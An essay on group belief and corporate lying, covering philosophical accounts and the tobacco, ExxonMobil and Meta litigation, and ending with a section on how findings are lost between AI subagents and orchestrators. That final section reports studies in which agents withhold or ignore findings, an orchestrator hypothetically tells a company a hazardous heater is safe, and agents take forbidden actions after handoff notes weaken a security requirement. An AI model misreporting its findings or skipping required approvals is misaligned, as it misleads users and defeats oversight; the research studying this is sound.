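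The comparison can also count against joint acceptance. If everyone in the department thinks someone else is better qualified, the department seems to be telling the administrators a small lie.

### A mistake or a lie

Schwengerer accepts that Philip Morris believes its official position and denies that it is lying. He thinks we blame the company for an intentional epistemic mistake. We expect everyone to keep their beliefs in line with their evidence, and the company fails to do this if the research is part of its evidence. If only the directors have the research, the company lacks evidence it should have.

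The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright gives this view some indirect support. In *Group Belief*, Lackey and Bright discussed the case with other philosophers at a 2020 conference. Bright imagines that the trickster Anansi magically makes a company's decision-makers sincerely believe the convenient conclusion that their bad procedures produced. Bright thinks this changes little about what we should object to, because the company still arranged its reasoning to give bad results. Regulators should hold it to good procedures whether or not anyone believes the results.

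Susanne Burri replied that lying adds malice. A group that lies presents its procedures as a fair way of weighing the evidence, and the public may conclude that reasonable people disagree when they don't. A merely negligent group doesn't intend to create this impression.

Schwengerer's explanation also leaves out the customers. Suppose a board adopts the position that smoking is safe, for the same financial reasons, but the company never tells anyone. It has made the same intentional mistake, but it hasn't wronged any customer with a false advertisement. Philip Morris' customers can complain that people who knew the truth arranged for them to hear the opposite. Schwengerer could add that it is wrong to pass on an unjustified belief, but that would only accuse the company of carelessness, which is less serious.

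Schwengerer could blame the directors personally for this. But then the company would not be guilty of the deception, and the directors might have retired or died by the time the customers fell ill.

Schwengerer's view also has the problem that a lawyer could prevent a company from lying by keeping one item off the board's agenda. Schwengerer agrees that a group lies if its members jointly accept one thing and the group then says the opposite. So if the board formally accepts that smoking is harmful and then decides to deny it, the company lies. If the board goes straight to the denial, the company doesn't lie, although the directors know the same facts and the customers read the same advertisements.

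### A position without a belief

In *Group belief reconceived*, De Ridder (2022) tries to save the joint acceptance account by adding a condition. A group believes what its operative members have committed it to only if they each think the procedure they used was likely to give a true answer in that case. The directors of Philip Morris chose their position for its effect on profits and know this is no way to find out whether smoking is safe. So the company doesn't believe smoking is safe. Groups can still have biased or wishful beliefs, because their members may wrongly trust a bad procedure.

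De Ridder considers a board that tries to avoid this condition. Its members have excellent evidence that smoking causes heart disease, but they find a respected academic who doubts it and agree to adopt his opinion. If they think he is wrong about smoking, the company doesn't believe what he says, even though he is usually reliable. If they think he knows something that outweighs their evidence, the company does believe it, but most of the directors would probably come to believe it too. De Ridder accepts that his condition makes it rare for a group to believe something that its members do not.

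If an official position isn't a belief, it may be what Cohen called acceptance, a policy of treating a claim as true in reasoning and action. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while privately thinking he is guilty. Hakli argues that joint acceptance produces only acceptance, never belief, because groups can adopt positions at will and nobody can believe things at will. Someone who wants to believe that a door is open can open it and look, but can't decide to believe it.

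De Ridder's condition explains why the company doesn't believe that smoking is safe, but not why it is lying. The directors never committed the company to the view that smoking is harmful, so on his account it doesn't believe that either. It therefore fails Lackey's requirement that a liar believe the opposite of what it says.

One could weaken the requirement, so that a group can lie by saying something it merely doesn't believe. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that this would count bullshit as lying. In one of Lackey's examples, BP's managers announce that the chemicals they are using to clean up an oil spill are safe, without caring whether this is true. Marsili prefers to call a group insincere if it is more confident that its statement is false than that it is true. This covers groups that are nearly sure their statement is false, but it doesn't help de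 Ridder, because a company with no view about smoking isn't more confident of one answer than the other. He may have to accept that BP lied too, but that doesn't seem a serious problem for his view.

### Speaking through a spokesperson

To lie, a company must also say something, and it usually does this through a spokesperson. In *Group assertion*, Lackey argues that the company itself then makes the assertion. The spokesperson must reasonably intend to convey the claim, have the authority to speak for the company on the subject, and speak in virtue of that authority. The company can assert something in this way even if every member objects to it.

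This fits with Lackey's view that a group's beliefs depend on its members' beliefs. Hyska (2023) explains in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that Lackey treats assertion differently from belief because we can authorise other people to speak for us but not to believe for us. Philip Morris can therefore say one thing through its press office but believe another because its directors believe it.

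Marsili thinks Lackey's account counts too much as assertion. Suppose a company knows that the batteries in its electronic cigarettes can explode, and advertises only that the smoke is safe. It intends to convey that the product is safe, so on Lackey's account it asserts this. Marsili thinks the company only implies it, and so misleads its customers without lying to them. On Marsili's account, to assert the claim for the company, a spokesperson must state it explicitly, present it as true and take responsibility for its truth on the company's behalf. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects Lackey and Marsili's shared assumption that groups assert things either through a spokesperson or by coordinating their members' actions.

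A company may also contradict its own beliefs without noticing. Hyska imagines a journalist asking a drug company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill. The spokesperson doesn't know what the company thinks, guesses that it is safe and says so. But most of the board believes it is unsafe because of confidential tests. On Lackey's account, the company has said something it believes is false, but it hasn't lied if it had no intention to deceive. That judgment seems right if the spokesperson's ignorance was an accident.

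But suppose one executive deliberately kept her uninformed so that the company could deceive the public without anyone else on the board intending it. If a company intends something only when most of its directors do, this company still hasn't lied. Lackey could say that a company's intentions depend on how it is organised and what it does, rather than on what most directors intend. Hyska points out that this is hard to reconcile with Lackey's reason for treating assertion as special, since we can't authorise other people to intend things for us either.

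Marsili's definition avoids this problem by not requiring an intention to deceive. Suppose Volkswagen has been caught cheating in emissions tests, and everyone has seen proof that the directors knew. A legal loophole protects them as long as the company denies it, so the company issues a denial that it expects nobody to believe. Marsili thinks the denial is still a lie. But if the board's beliefs are the drug company's beliefs, the definition also makes the spokesperson's honest guess a lie by the company, which seems too harsh.

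### Directors who distrust their scientists

The directors of Philip Morris all agree about smoking, but real companies may be divided. *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio 2022) describes a fossil fuel company whose scientists have confirmed in an internal report that climate science is sound. The directors sincerely think climate change is a socialist ploy, and the company advertises that there is no proof that fossil fuels have affected global temperatures.

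If the directors determine what the company believes, it believes its advertisement and isn't lying. Hormio replies that the operative members, those who determine what the company believes, differ from question to question. The scientists are the operative members on whether climate science is reliable, and the directors on what to do about it. The company therefore shares its scientists' belief that the science is reliable, so the advertisement is a lie.

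Hormio also proposes two conditions for an honest statement by an organisation about its area of expertise. The statement must not conflict with what the relevant parts of the organisation know, unless there is a coherent reason for the change. The organisation must also have formed its position in good faith from the best available evidence. By this test, the US Environmental Protection Agency lied in 2019 when its new head said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, even if he believed it. His statement contradicted years of reports by the agency's scientists, and no new evidence justified the change.

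A finance director's opinion plausibly shouldn't settle what a company believes about the climate. But Hormio's view makes it hard to explain how a board could be sincerely wrong. Hormio suggests that a position based on bias is closer to a desire than a belief, yet people often believe things because they want them to be true.

Schwengerer's diagnosis of an epistemic mistake fits these directors much better than it fits those of Philip Morris. The advertisement seems dishonest because it conceals the report. If the company had said in it that its scientists accepted climate change and that the directors thought the scientists were wrong, the advertisement would have been foolish but honest.

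### Doing without group beliefs

What the company believes may have no single answer. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, considers the sentence "In the 1960s, Philip Morris believed that cigarette smoke contains several carcinogens". It could mean that most of the employees, most of the executives, or the chief scientists believed this. It could also mean that the company had reached this conclusion through its official procedures, or that its behaviour made most sense if it believed this. In Lackey's case, the company might hold the belief in the sense that its executives do, but not in the sense that it reached the conclusion through its official procedures.

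Pettigrew argues that this ambiguity does harm. If someone says that Bangladesh believes Russia's invasion of Ukraine is just, the claim might be true of its leading officials and false of most of its citizens. A listener who thinks it is about the citizens could become hostile to people who oppose the invasion. When misunderstanding is likely, he recommends that we stop ascribing beliefs to groups and say more exactly what we mean.

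Hyska, following Lackey, warns that if groups had no beliefs, we could never hold them responsible for lying. Pettigrew doesn't deny that groups have beliefs, but he thinks a company can be liable whatever it believes. Suppose you are pouring a friend a drink from a bottle in the fridge when a message arrives. The preview warns that one of the bottles contains white spirit, but you don't open the message to find out which, and your friend becomes seriously ill. You are liable although you didn't know the drink was dangerous. Pettigrew thinks a company is similarly liable if it designs its procedures so that it never officially learns about the dangers of its products.

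The comparison is too kind to Philip Morris, whose directors have read the message. But Pettigrew's advice works well here. Customers learn most of what they need to know from the statement that the directors all knew smoking was harmful and had the company deny it, without anyone first having to settle what the company believed. We can divide the question of justification in the same way. The directors' beliefs are justified, and the procedure that produced the official position took no account of the evidence.

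### What a company's conduct can show

In one of Pettigrew's senses of "belief", a company believes whatever best explains its behaviour. At the 2020 conference, Bill Wringe suggested repairing the joint acceptance account by saying that a group believes what its members have jointly accepted unless believing the opposite would make better sense of its behaviour. Wringe argued that Philip Morris seems to be lying because it does things that make sense only if smoking is harmful, such as looking for evidence to confuse the debate.

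Lackey replied that good liars assert, act and reason just as sincere believers do. That is true of what they do in public, but a company that lies to make money has little reason to act on the lie in private when doing so would cost it money. The most useful evidence therefore comes from decisions the company didn't expect outsiders to see.

Even then, some conduct is ambiguous. A company might save money for lawsuits because it expects people to sue, whether or not its cigarettes are dangerous. It might develop a filter to reassure nervous smokers. Spending heavily to remove carcinogens without advertising it would be stronger evidence that the company believed smoking was harmful. If the company also sold life insurance and charged smokers twice as much as other people, it might think smokers die younger for other reasons, such as drinking more. A sales plan that estimated how many customers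 would die of lung cancer, and how many new smokers the company would need to replace them, would be hard to explain unless the company believed that smoking was harmful.

Other conduct would suggest that the company believed its official position. For example, it might sell life insurance to smokers at the normal price, or cancel its research on safer cigarettes because it saw no danger to remove. The minutes of the meeting where the board adopted the position would also help, because under De Ridder's condition it matters whether the directors asked their scientists if the position was true or only asked their lawyers if it was safe to state.

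If the company's denial that smoking was harmful was only a policy, it should have depended on the consequences of stating it, not on the evidence. Suppose the board ignored ten new studies, then dropped the denial the day after a new law protected the company from lawsuits. This would show that the company never believed the denial, but not whether it believed smoking was harmful or had no view. To find out, we would need to know whether its private plans consistently assumed that smoking was dangerous. If the insurance department assumed it was, the product designers assumed it wasn't, and nobody had tried to reconcile them, the company might have no view of its own.

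A company's secret plans can outlast the directors who made them. If the insurance prices were built into the company's software, the company would go on charging smokers more after every director had left. This offers a reply to a defender of joint acceptance, who could object that the plans reveal only what the directors believe. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* defends the view that a group can know something none of its members knows, if its system for handling information works properly for the group's purposes. Such a system can include devices that store or process information. On this view, the company might know that smoking kills even if nobody who still worked there did. Lackey's example could then refute the joint acceptance account without showing that a company's beliefs depend on those of its members.

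## What real companies knew and what they said

Lackey stipulates in her thought experiments that every director of Philip Morris knows smoking is dangerous. For a real company, someone has to use memos, testimony and public statements to work out who knew what. Courts have done this most thoroughly for tobacco companies.

### The tobacco industry

In 1999, the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their trade organisations under a racketeering law, accusing them of deceiving the public for decades about smoking. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). Three D.C. Circuit judges upheld most of the ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), which also summarises the main findings.

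The industry's official position goes back to 1953, when the presidents of five manufacturers met to discuss growing public worry about smoking and hired a public relations firm. They agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than anyone else's. In January 1954, the manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it, they said that cigarettes were not injurious to health, that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and that more research was needed. They held this "open question" position for more than forty years.

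Meanwhile, people inside the companies increasingly accepted that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive. They also knew that smokers who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to take more or deeper puffs to get their usual nicotine. These smokers take in more tar as well, so low-tar cigarettes are no safer. For some time, the companies understood this better than regulators did.

| Company | Inside | In public |
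|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris, on pregnancy | In about 1969, the head of research, Helmut Wakeham, gave the president, Joseph Cullman, information about the danger | In 1971, Cullman denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies |
| R.J. Reynolds, on disease | Its scientists wrote that the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes was "now well established" | 28 years later, it advertised the link between smoking and disease as "an open controversy" |
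| British American Tobacco, on low-tar cigarettes | A 1978 memo acknowledged that most habitual smokers compensate for weaker cigarettes | The manufacturers promoted low-tar brands to worried smokers as less harmful |
| Philip Morris, on addiction | Executives, scientists and marketing staff widely accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction | The chief executive compared smokers' attachment to cigarettes with an attachment to Gummi Bears |

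Much of the evidence about Philip Morris came from William Farone, a scientist who worked there for 18 years. He testified that he never talked with a scientist at the company who denied that smoking causes disease. The executives he spoke to didn't dispute the evidence either, and mostly discussed how the company should respond to it. Philip Morris had hired him in 1976 largely to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, and he took this as an implicit admission that its existing cigarettes made people ill. The conversations are better evidence of what people at the company believed than the hiring, which could have been for show.

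The manufacturers also shaped the evidence that reached everyone else. They filled the boards of the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research with their own executives, and used both bodies to fund "special projects" that would produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. They had no objective science on their side about secondhand smoke and feared that their own research would go against them, so they set up the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund studies that would look independent. A favourable study is much weaker evidence if its sponsors would have suppressed an unfavourable one, but people who thought the centre was independent had no reason to discount its studies.

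Lawyers were involved in both the companies' private discussions of the dangers of smoking and their public denials. In 1977, Philip Morris's assistant general counsel, Alexander Holtzman, sent Cullman a "warning" that a research project sponsored by several of the companies had found that exposure to cigarette smoke causes emphysema. The fact that a lawyer sent this as a warning suggests that the company saw the result partly as a legal danger. The company's general counsel publicly declared that nobody had found any ingredient in tobacco or smoke that causes human disease. The government presented evidence that the companies' employees and attorneys had destroyed documents and concealed research. The trial judge found that the companies had suppressed information partly to limit their liability in court.

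The judge rejected parts of the government's case. She found no proof that the companies had deliberately avoided safer designs, and she found that one manufacturer, Liggett, had left the conspiracy by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer and by helping the authorities with their claims against the others. This looks more like a change of legal strategy than a discovery about smoking, since the evidence had been available for decades. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, the judge ordered other manufacturers to keep their internal litigation documents public for 15 years, so outsiders have been able to check much of the record.

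The real companies' official position was more cautious than the one in Lackey's example. They did claim that cigarettes were harmless, but they mainly said that the question was open. A company that says a question is open hasn't committed itself to the opposite of what its directors believe, but it is still misleading people if its directors think the evidence has settled the matter. William Kloepfer, who ran public relations at the Tobacco Institute, wrote to warn its president that their basic position might lead to a finding that they were making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

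The timing also differed from Lackey's case, in which the directors know the facts before they choose what the company will say. The tobacco presidents chose their position in 1953, before the companies did much of their own research, and their successors kept it as the evidence grew. The position might have begun as genuine doubt, or at least as hope, and turned into a lie without anyone deciding to start lying.

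### Whose knowledge counts in law

The companies could be liable for fraud only if they intended to deceive, so the courts had to decide whose state of mind counts as a company's. One approach is to look for particular employees who knew the truth. Another, which lawyers call the collective knowledge doctrine, is to add together what different employees knew.

The best-known case of adding up employees' knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. As LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* recounts, a customer called James McDonough made 31 large withdrawals from one branch between May 1983 and July 1984, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece. The government prosecuted the bank for knowingly failing to report the withdrawals, and the trial judge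 told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge. Under that instruction, if a teller knew only about a withdrawal and a colleague knew only the rule, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeal court upheld the conviction.

The doctrine stops a company from escaping its duties by dividing the relevant facts among its staff. It resembles the pooled view of group evidence, and it works best when the conclusion is obvious once the facts are combined. Anyone who knows both the rule and the withdrawal can see at once that a report is due. Under the doctrine, the heater company would count as knowing all three bad test results, but concluding that the heater is probably dangerous would take a further calculation, which nobody has done.

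Lackey rejects adding up even in the simplified bank case, because her account requires members who are justified in the belief, and nobody there believes that a report is due. She also argues that someone who knows something can normally act on it, but two facts that nobody had put together could not have led anyone at the bank to file a report. Adding up also treats a bank whose staff never shared what they knew like one whose staff shared it and kept quiet.

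Lackey can still blame the bank for failing to know what it should have known. Similarly, according to LexPlug, a company can also break this rule wilfully through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal duties. This seems a better description of a bank that never trained its tellers than the claim that it knew a report was due.

In the *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, the tobacco companies made it a central issue that the trial judge had, they argued, wrongly based their intent to defraud on their collective knowledge. The D.C. Circuit also doubted the collective knowledge theory. It quoted one of its earlier decisions, which said that a company's knowledge of facts can accumulate from various employees, but a wrongful intention must belong to specific employees. It even cited the Bank of New England decision in support of its doubts. To decide whether a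 company's statement was fraudulent, the judges therefore looked to the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved it.

They upheld the ruling anyway, because the trial judge had also found that individual executives knew their statements were false or misleading. Usually this was an inference, which the appeal judges set out roughly as follows:

1. The company's research establishes something, such as that smoking is addictive.
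2. People in the company acknowledge it in memos, which may or may not reach the executive who later speaks in public.
3. That executive, or another of high rank, publicly states the opposite.

A court may infer from this pattern that the executive intended to deceive. If so many people in the company knew the truth, the executive was at least reckless about it, which is enough for fraud. The law then attributes the executive's intention to the company.

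R.J. Reynolds disputed this in a petition to the Supreme Court, arguing that there was no finding that any individual had said anything they believed to be false (RJR 2010). That is hard to reconcile with the finding that Cullman contradicted what his head of research had told him. The argument is stronger for executives who might never have seen the relevant memos. The inference that executives knew the truth is strong for the claim that smoking causes disease, which, on Farone's evidence, nobody at Philip Morris seriously disputed. It is weaker for how smokers use low-tar cigarettes. Farone described the industry's superior knowledge of this as closely held, so an executive could have approved an advertisement for "light" cigarettes without having that knowledge.

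The legal test and Lackey's account can give different results when some officers know more than others. One dishonest officer can be enough to make a company guilty of fraud, but on Lackey's account one officer's belief usually doesn't count as the company's. If Cullman had been the only person in charge who knew about the danger to babies, his denial could still have been the company's fraud, although Lackey might have to say that the company had no belief on the subject. The legal test also easily covers Hyska's executive, who keeps a spokesperson uninformed so that the company can deceive the public. If the executive ordered or approved the statement, the company can be guilty of fraud even though the spokesperson was sincere and most of the board didn't intend to deceive anyone.

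### ExxonMobil

Journalists discovered in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about potentially catastrophic global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Science, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how accurate the company's predictions were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 projections of future temperatures, reported between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics, and four came from outside research.

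The researchers counted a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain any difference between it and the warming that followed. Scientists who understood the climate well could still fail this test if they misjudged future emissions. So the researchers also compared how much warming each projection implied for a given increase in the heat that greenhouse gases trap.

| Test | All 16 projections | Counting each graph or table once |
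|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming for a given increase in trapped heat | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Vague projections pass such tests more easily than precise ones, so Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 100 per cent means the projection matched the actual warming perfectly, and zero means it did no better than assuming no change. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent on the first measure and 75 per cent on the second. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent on the first measure.

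Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral observers. But the documents and papers are public, so anyone can compare their figures with the temperature record.

A manager who read the company's warming projections in 1982 had good reason to expect warming, though perhaps not to be sure how much. The company's scientists had used serious methods and reached about the same results as academic and government scientists, with about the same uncertainty. The projections' accuracy doesn't show that managers had knowledge when they read them, because a lucky guess could also have been accurate and the later warming was not part of anyone's evidence at the time.

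In 1982, Exxon circulated a briefing with a graph of one of the projections widely among its management. The briefing was marked for authorised company use only, and a manager presented the same graph at an internal conference in 1984. But Exxon's science was never as secret as the tobacco industry's. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, which anyone could read. The company's leaders distorted the science more than they withheld it, mostly by exaggerating how uncertain it was.

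In 2000, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, although the company's own scientists had been making them for more than twenty years. Raymond also claimed in his report that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. That claim conflicts less clearly with the company's research, since its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. But Raymond was still talking about sun spots and the wobble of the Earth in a television interview in 2005, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, described the main causes of climate change as uncertain.

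The three steps that the D.C. Circuit allowed against tobacco executives could also apply to Raymond, but they would support a weaker conclusion. A forecast leaves more room for honest doubt than a study of smokers who have already died, and a briefing that managers saw in 1982 doesn't prove what a chief executive believed 18 years later. ExxonMobil may have been like Hormio's fossil fuel company, whose directors sincerely distrust their own scientists. Even so, by 2005 someone in Raymond's position would have been reckless to talk about sun spots without finding out what ExxonMobil's scientists thought.

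### Social media and minors

Thousands of US lawsuits now accuse social media companies of knowingly getting children addicted to their platforms. Some of the most damaging evidence concerns Project Mercury, a 2020 study at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts suing Meta allege that it then shut the research down instead of publishing the results. According to Reuters' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, they also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products were harmful to teenage girls.

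KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports Meta's reply that the study's method was flawed. TechSpot describes internal correspondence that attributed the results to negative press about social media. This worry is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and then report that they do. But a company that wanted to know could have run a better study, perhaps by asking a comparison group to give up something else. If Meta stopped the research, as the districts allege, it gave up its best chance to find out whether the objection was right.

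The statement to Congress may also be less clearly false than it sounds, since a week-long study of Facebook users in general would not measure the harm to teenage girls. But if the people who prepared the statement knew about the study, leaving it out was still misleading.

Meta also did other research on the subject besides Project Mercury. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) examines 19 internal studies from documents that a whistleblower gave to US regulators, and lists 70 recommendations from them. One study concerned a plan to make the number of likes on a post less visible. The lawsuits have also exposed private conversations among staff, and the title of The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) comes from one of them. Such remarks show that some employees were worried, but a joke between colleagues isn't a research finding, and the people who made it may have had no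 say in what Meta told the public.

The litigation has gone badly for the companies, but it has not settled what they knew. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Later reporting put the total at up to $18 billion, with nearly every state and territory included (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*, 2026).

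A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, began with jury selection in late October. Meta settled with both, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant, had settled by 2 November. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

A company can be negligent about a danger it doesn't know of, and a settlement ends a claim without a court deciding whether it was true. The public record on Meta therefore contains nothing like the tobacco judgment, in which a judge heard months of evidence and made findings about what executives knew. It consists largely of documents its opponents chose to quote, and those documents might look better or worse after a full trial.

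### Uneven knowledge

What people knew in these companies depended on the subject, the year and their jobs, whereas Lackey's directors all know the same things. At Philip Morris, both scientists and executives seem to have accepted that smoking caused disease. At Exxon, scientists wrote the projections, managers received a briefing, and chief executives spoke to the public, though they may or may not have believed the projections. At Meta, researchers had a result that the company distrusted or found inconvenient.

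This affects which cases are exceptions to the principle that a group is justified whenever its operative members are. As in Lackey's example, whether Philip Morris is an exception depends on what the company believed. If Meta's leaders sincerely thought that Project Mercury was unsound, they did not share the researchers' belief, so the split was between two groups of members. Hormio would reply that the researchers are the operative members on a scientific question, which would make Meta's case more like Philip Morris's. But Meta's researchers didn't decide what the company told Congress, and it would be odd to say they settled the company's view when other people could stop their work.

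Uneven knowledge can also be useful to a company. A spokesperson who believes what she says is more convincing than one who is lying, and she can't reveal what she doesn't know. Farone testified that his supervisors at Philip Morris tried to restrict any public acknowledgement of how people smoked low-tar cigarettes. The fewer staff who know such a fact, the more will sincerely repeat the official position. Some of them may be unjustified, like Schwengerer's executives who read only the friendly newspapers. Others may have asked the right questions and received false answers. The thought experiments leave these people out, although in a large company they could easily outnumber the people who know.

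Serious private doubts among staff are not a case of this kind if their company makes no contrary official claim. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Neither company claimed in its reply that the models were safe to release, and senior people at both have expressed similar worries in public. It would become a case of this kind if a company declared such a model safe while the people responsible for that decision had good reason to believe it wasn't.

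## How findings are lost or changed between AI subagents and their orchestrator

A spokesperson can sincerely repeat a falsehood because nobody has told her what the company's scientists found. Something similar can happen in an AI system that divides its work among agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to do things like search the web, run code and edit files. In many systems, an orchestrator agent splits up the user's task, assigns the parts to subagents, and writes the final answer from their reports. The agents may all be copies of the same model, but each has its own instructions and its own record of what it has read and done, so the orchestrator usually learns what a subagent found only from the subagent's report.

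Suppose the heater company asks such a system whether its next model is ready to sell. The laboratory's files show that the heater passed every required test, but that two of 40 heaters caught fire when someone covered the vent. The system could lose or change the finding about the fires at any of five steps.

1. **Dividing the task.** The orchestrator gives the test files to one subagent and customers' complaints about older models to another. The complaints show that people often dry clothes on their heaters, which makes the fires much more worrying, but neither subagent sees both facts.
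2. **Briefing the subagents.** The orchestrator asks only whether the heater passed the required tests. Those tests leave the vent uncovered, so the subagent can correctly answer yes without mentioning the fires.
3. **Receiving the reports.** The subagent describes the fires on the ninth page of its report, and the orchestrator reads only the first.
4. **Condensing them.** The orchestrator reads about the fires but writes in its notes that the heater passed its tests "with minor issues under misuse".
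5. **Writing the answer.** One subagent recommends delaying the launch and the others recommend going ahead, so the orchestrator sides with the majority. It tells the company that extensive testing has shown the heater to be safe.

The company would get much the same answer in every case.

### Problems that fall between the parts

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the program was tested on 100 more patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging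 one costs $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient.

In the team version, a manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. The coders could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, so stronger models don't always lose more by working in teams.

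Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A coder assigned one part of a program may never run the whole program, and so never see that it sends sick patients home. A coder that does see this may ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. We often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since agents that go beyond their instructions can also do damage. But nine agents that each stay within their tasks can fail to fix a danger that a single agent would have found and fixed.

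### Reports that nobody sends or uses

A subagent may also find something important and not report it, or the orchestrator may ignore its report. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common this is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They worked with six expert annotators to draw up a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST, and applied it to 1,642 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks. Withholding information made up 0.85 per cent of the failures, ignoring another agent's input 1.90 per cent, and losing track of earlier parts of the conversation 2.80 per cent.

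These shares are small, but such failures are easy to miss because a missing sentence is harder to notice in a record than a step that an agent repeats five times. It can also be hard to say which failure occurred. In one example, an agent in charge of a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what kind of username a login required. The supervisor didn't ask, and the task failed after repeated attempts. One could blame either agent. The models were also much weaker than today's.

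*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the MAST labels to three small open models, partly on tasks where each agent has private facts, like the hidden-profile tests described earlier. Agents withheld information in 18.5 per cent of conversations. This is much higher than the earlier figure, but that was a share of all failures, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, withholding is probably much more common when a task depends on facts that only one agent has. Training the models to share information made them ignore one another less often but barely changed the rate of withholding, which was 18.7 per cent afterwards.

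Other classifications describe related failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes "delegation without integration", where a lead agent hands out work and then doesn't use the results. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes ignored corrections, where one agent points out a mistake and the others carry on regardless. These classifications help people recognise a failure, but they don't measure how often orchestrators in everyday use ignore a report.

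### What summaries leave out

A summary can keep a fact but lose its practical consequence. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with simulated office tasks. In one, an agent has to send a document outside the company before a deadline, but policy requires a security review first. A reviewing agent correctly notices that nobody has approved the document. The system then produces a handoff note for a final agent, which sees the note but not the full policy and decides what to do. In the paper's illustration, the note describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the final agent tries to send the document.

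The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In every run the reviewer had noticed the problem, so any loss happened afterwards.

| How the requirement reached the final agent | Requirement weakened or lost | Final agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, but with the note's structure intact | 27.8% | 0% |
| Worked into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
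| Alongside repeated claims that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| With responsibility for it left to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened several times in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated shortening damaged the most notes, but leaving the requirement to someone else led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. Perhaps a note saying that someone else will handle the approval gives the final agent a reason to go ahead, while a note that has only lost details doesn't.

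These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues chose conditions likely to weaken a requirement, and they set up the final agent to proceed if it saw only caveats. Their test was also strict, since a note could fail by omitting who could give approval. Still, the reviewers had found the problem every time, and even what the researchers call a normal handoff weakened the requirement in all 48 runs of a smaller comparison. More than half of those runs ended in a forbidden action.

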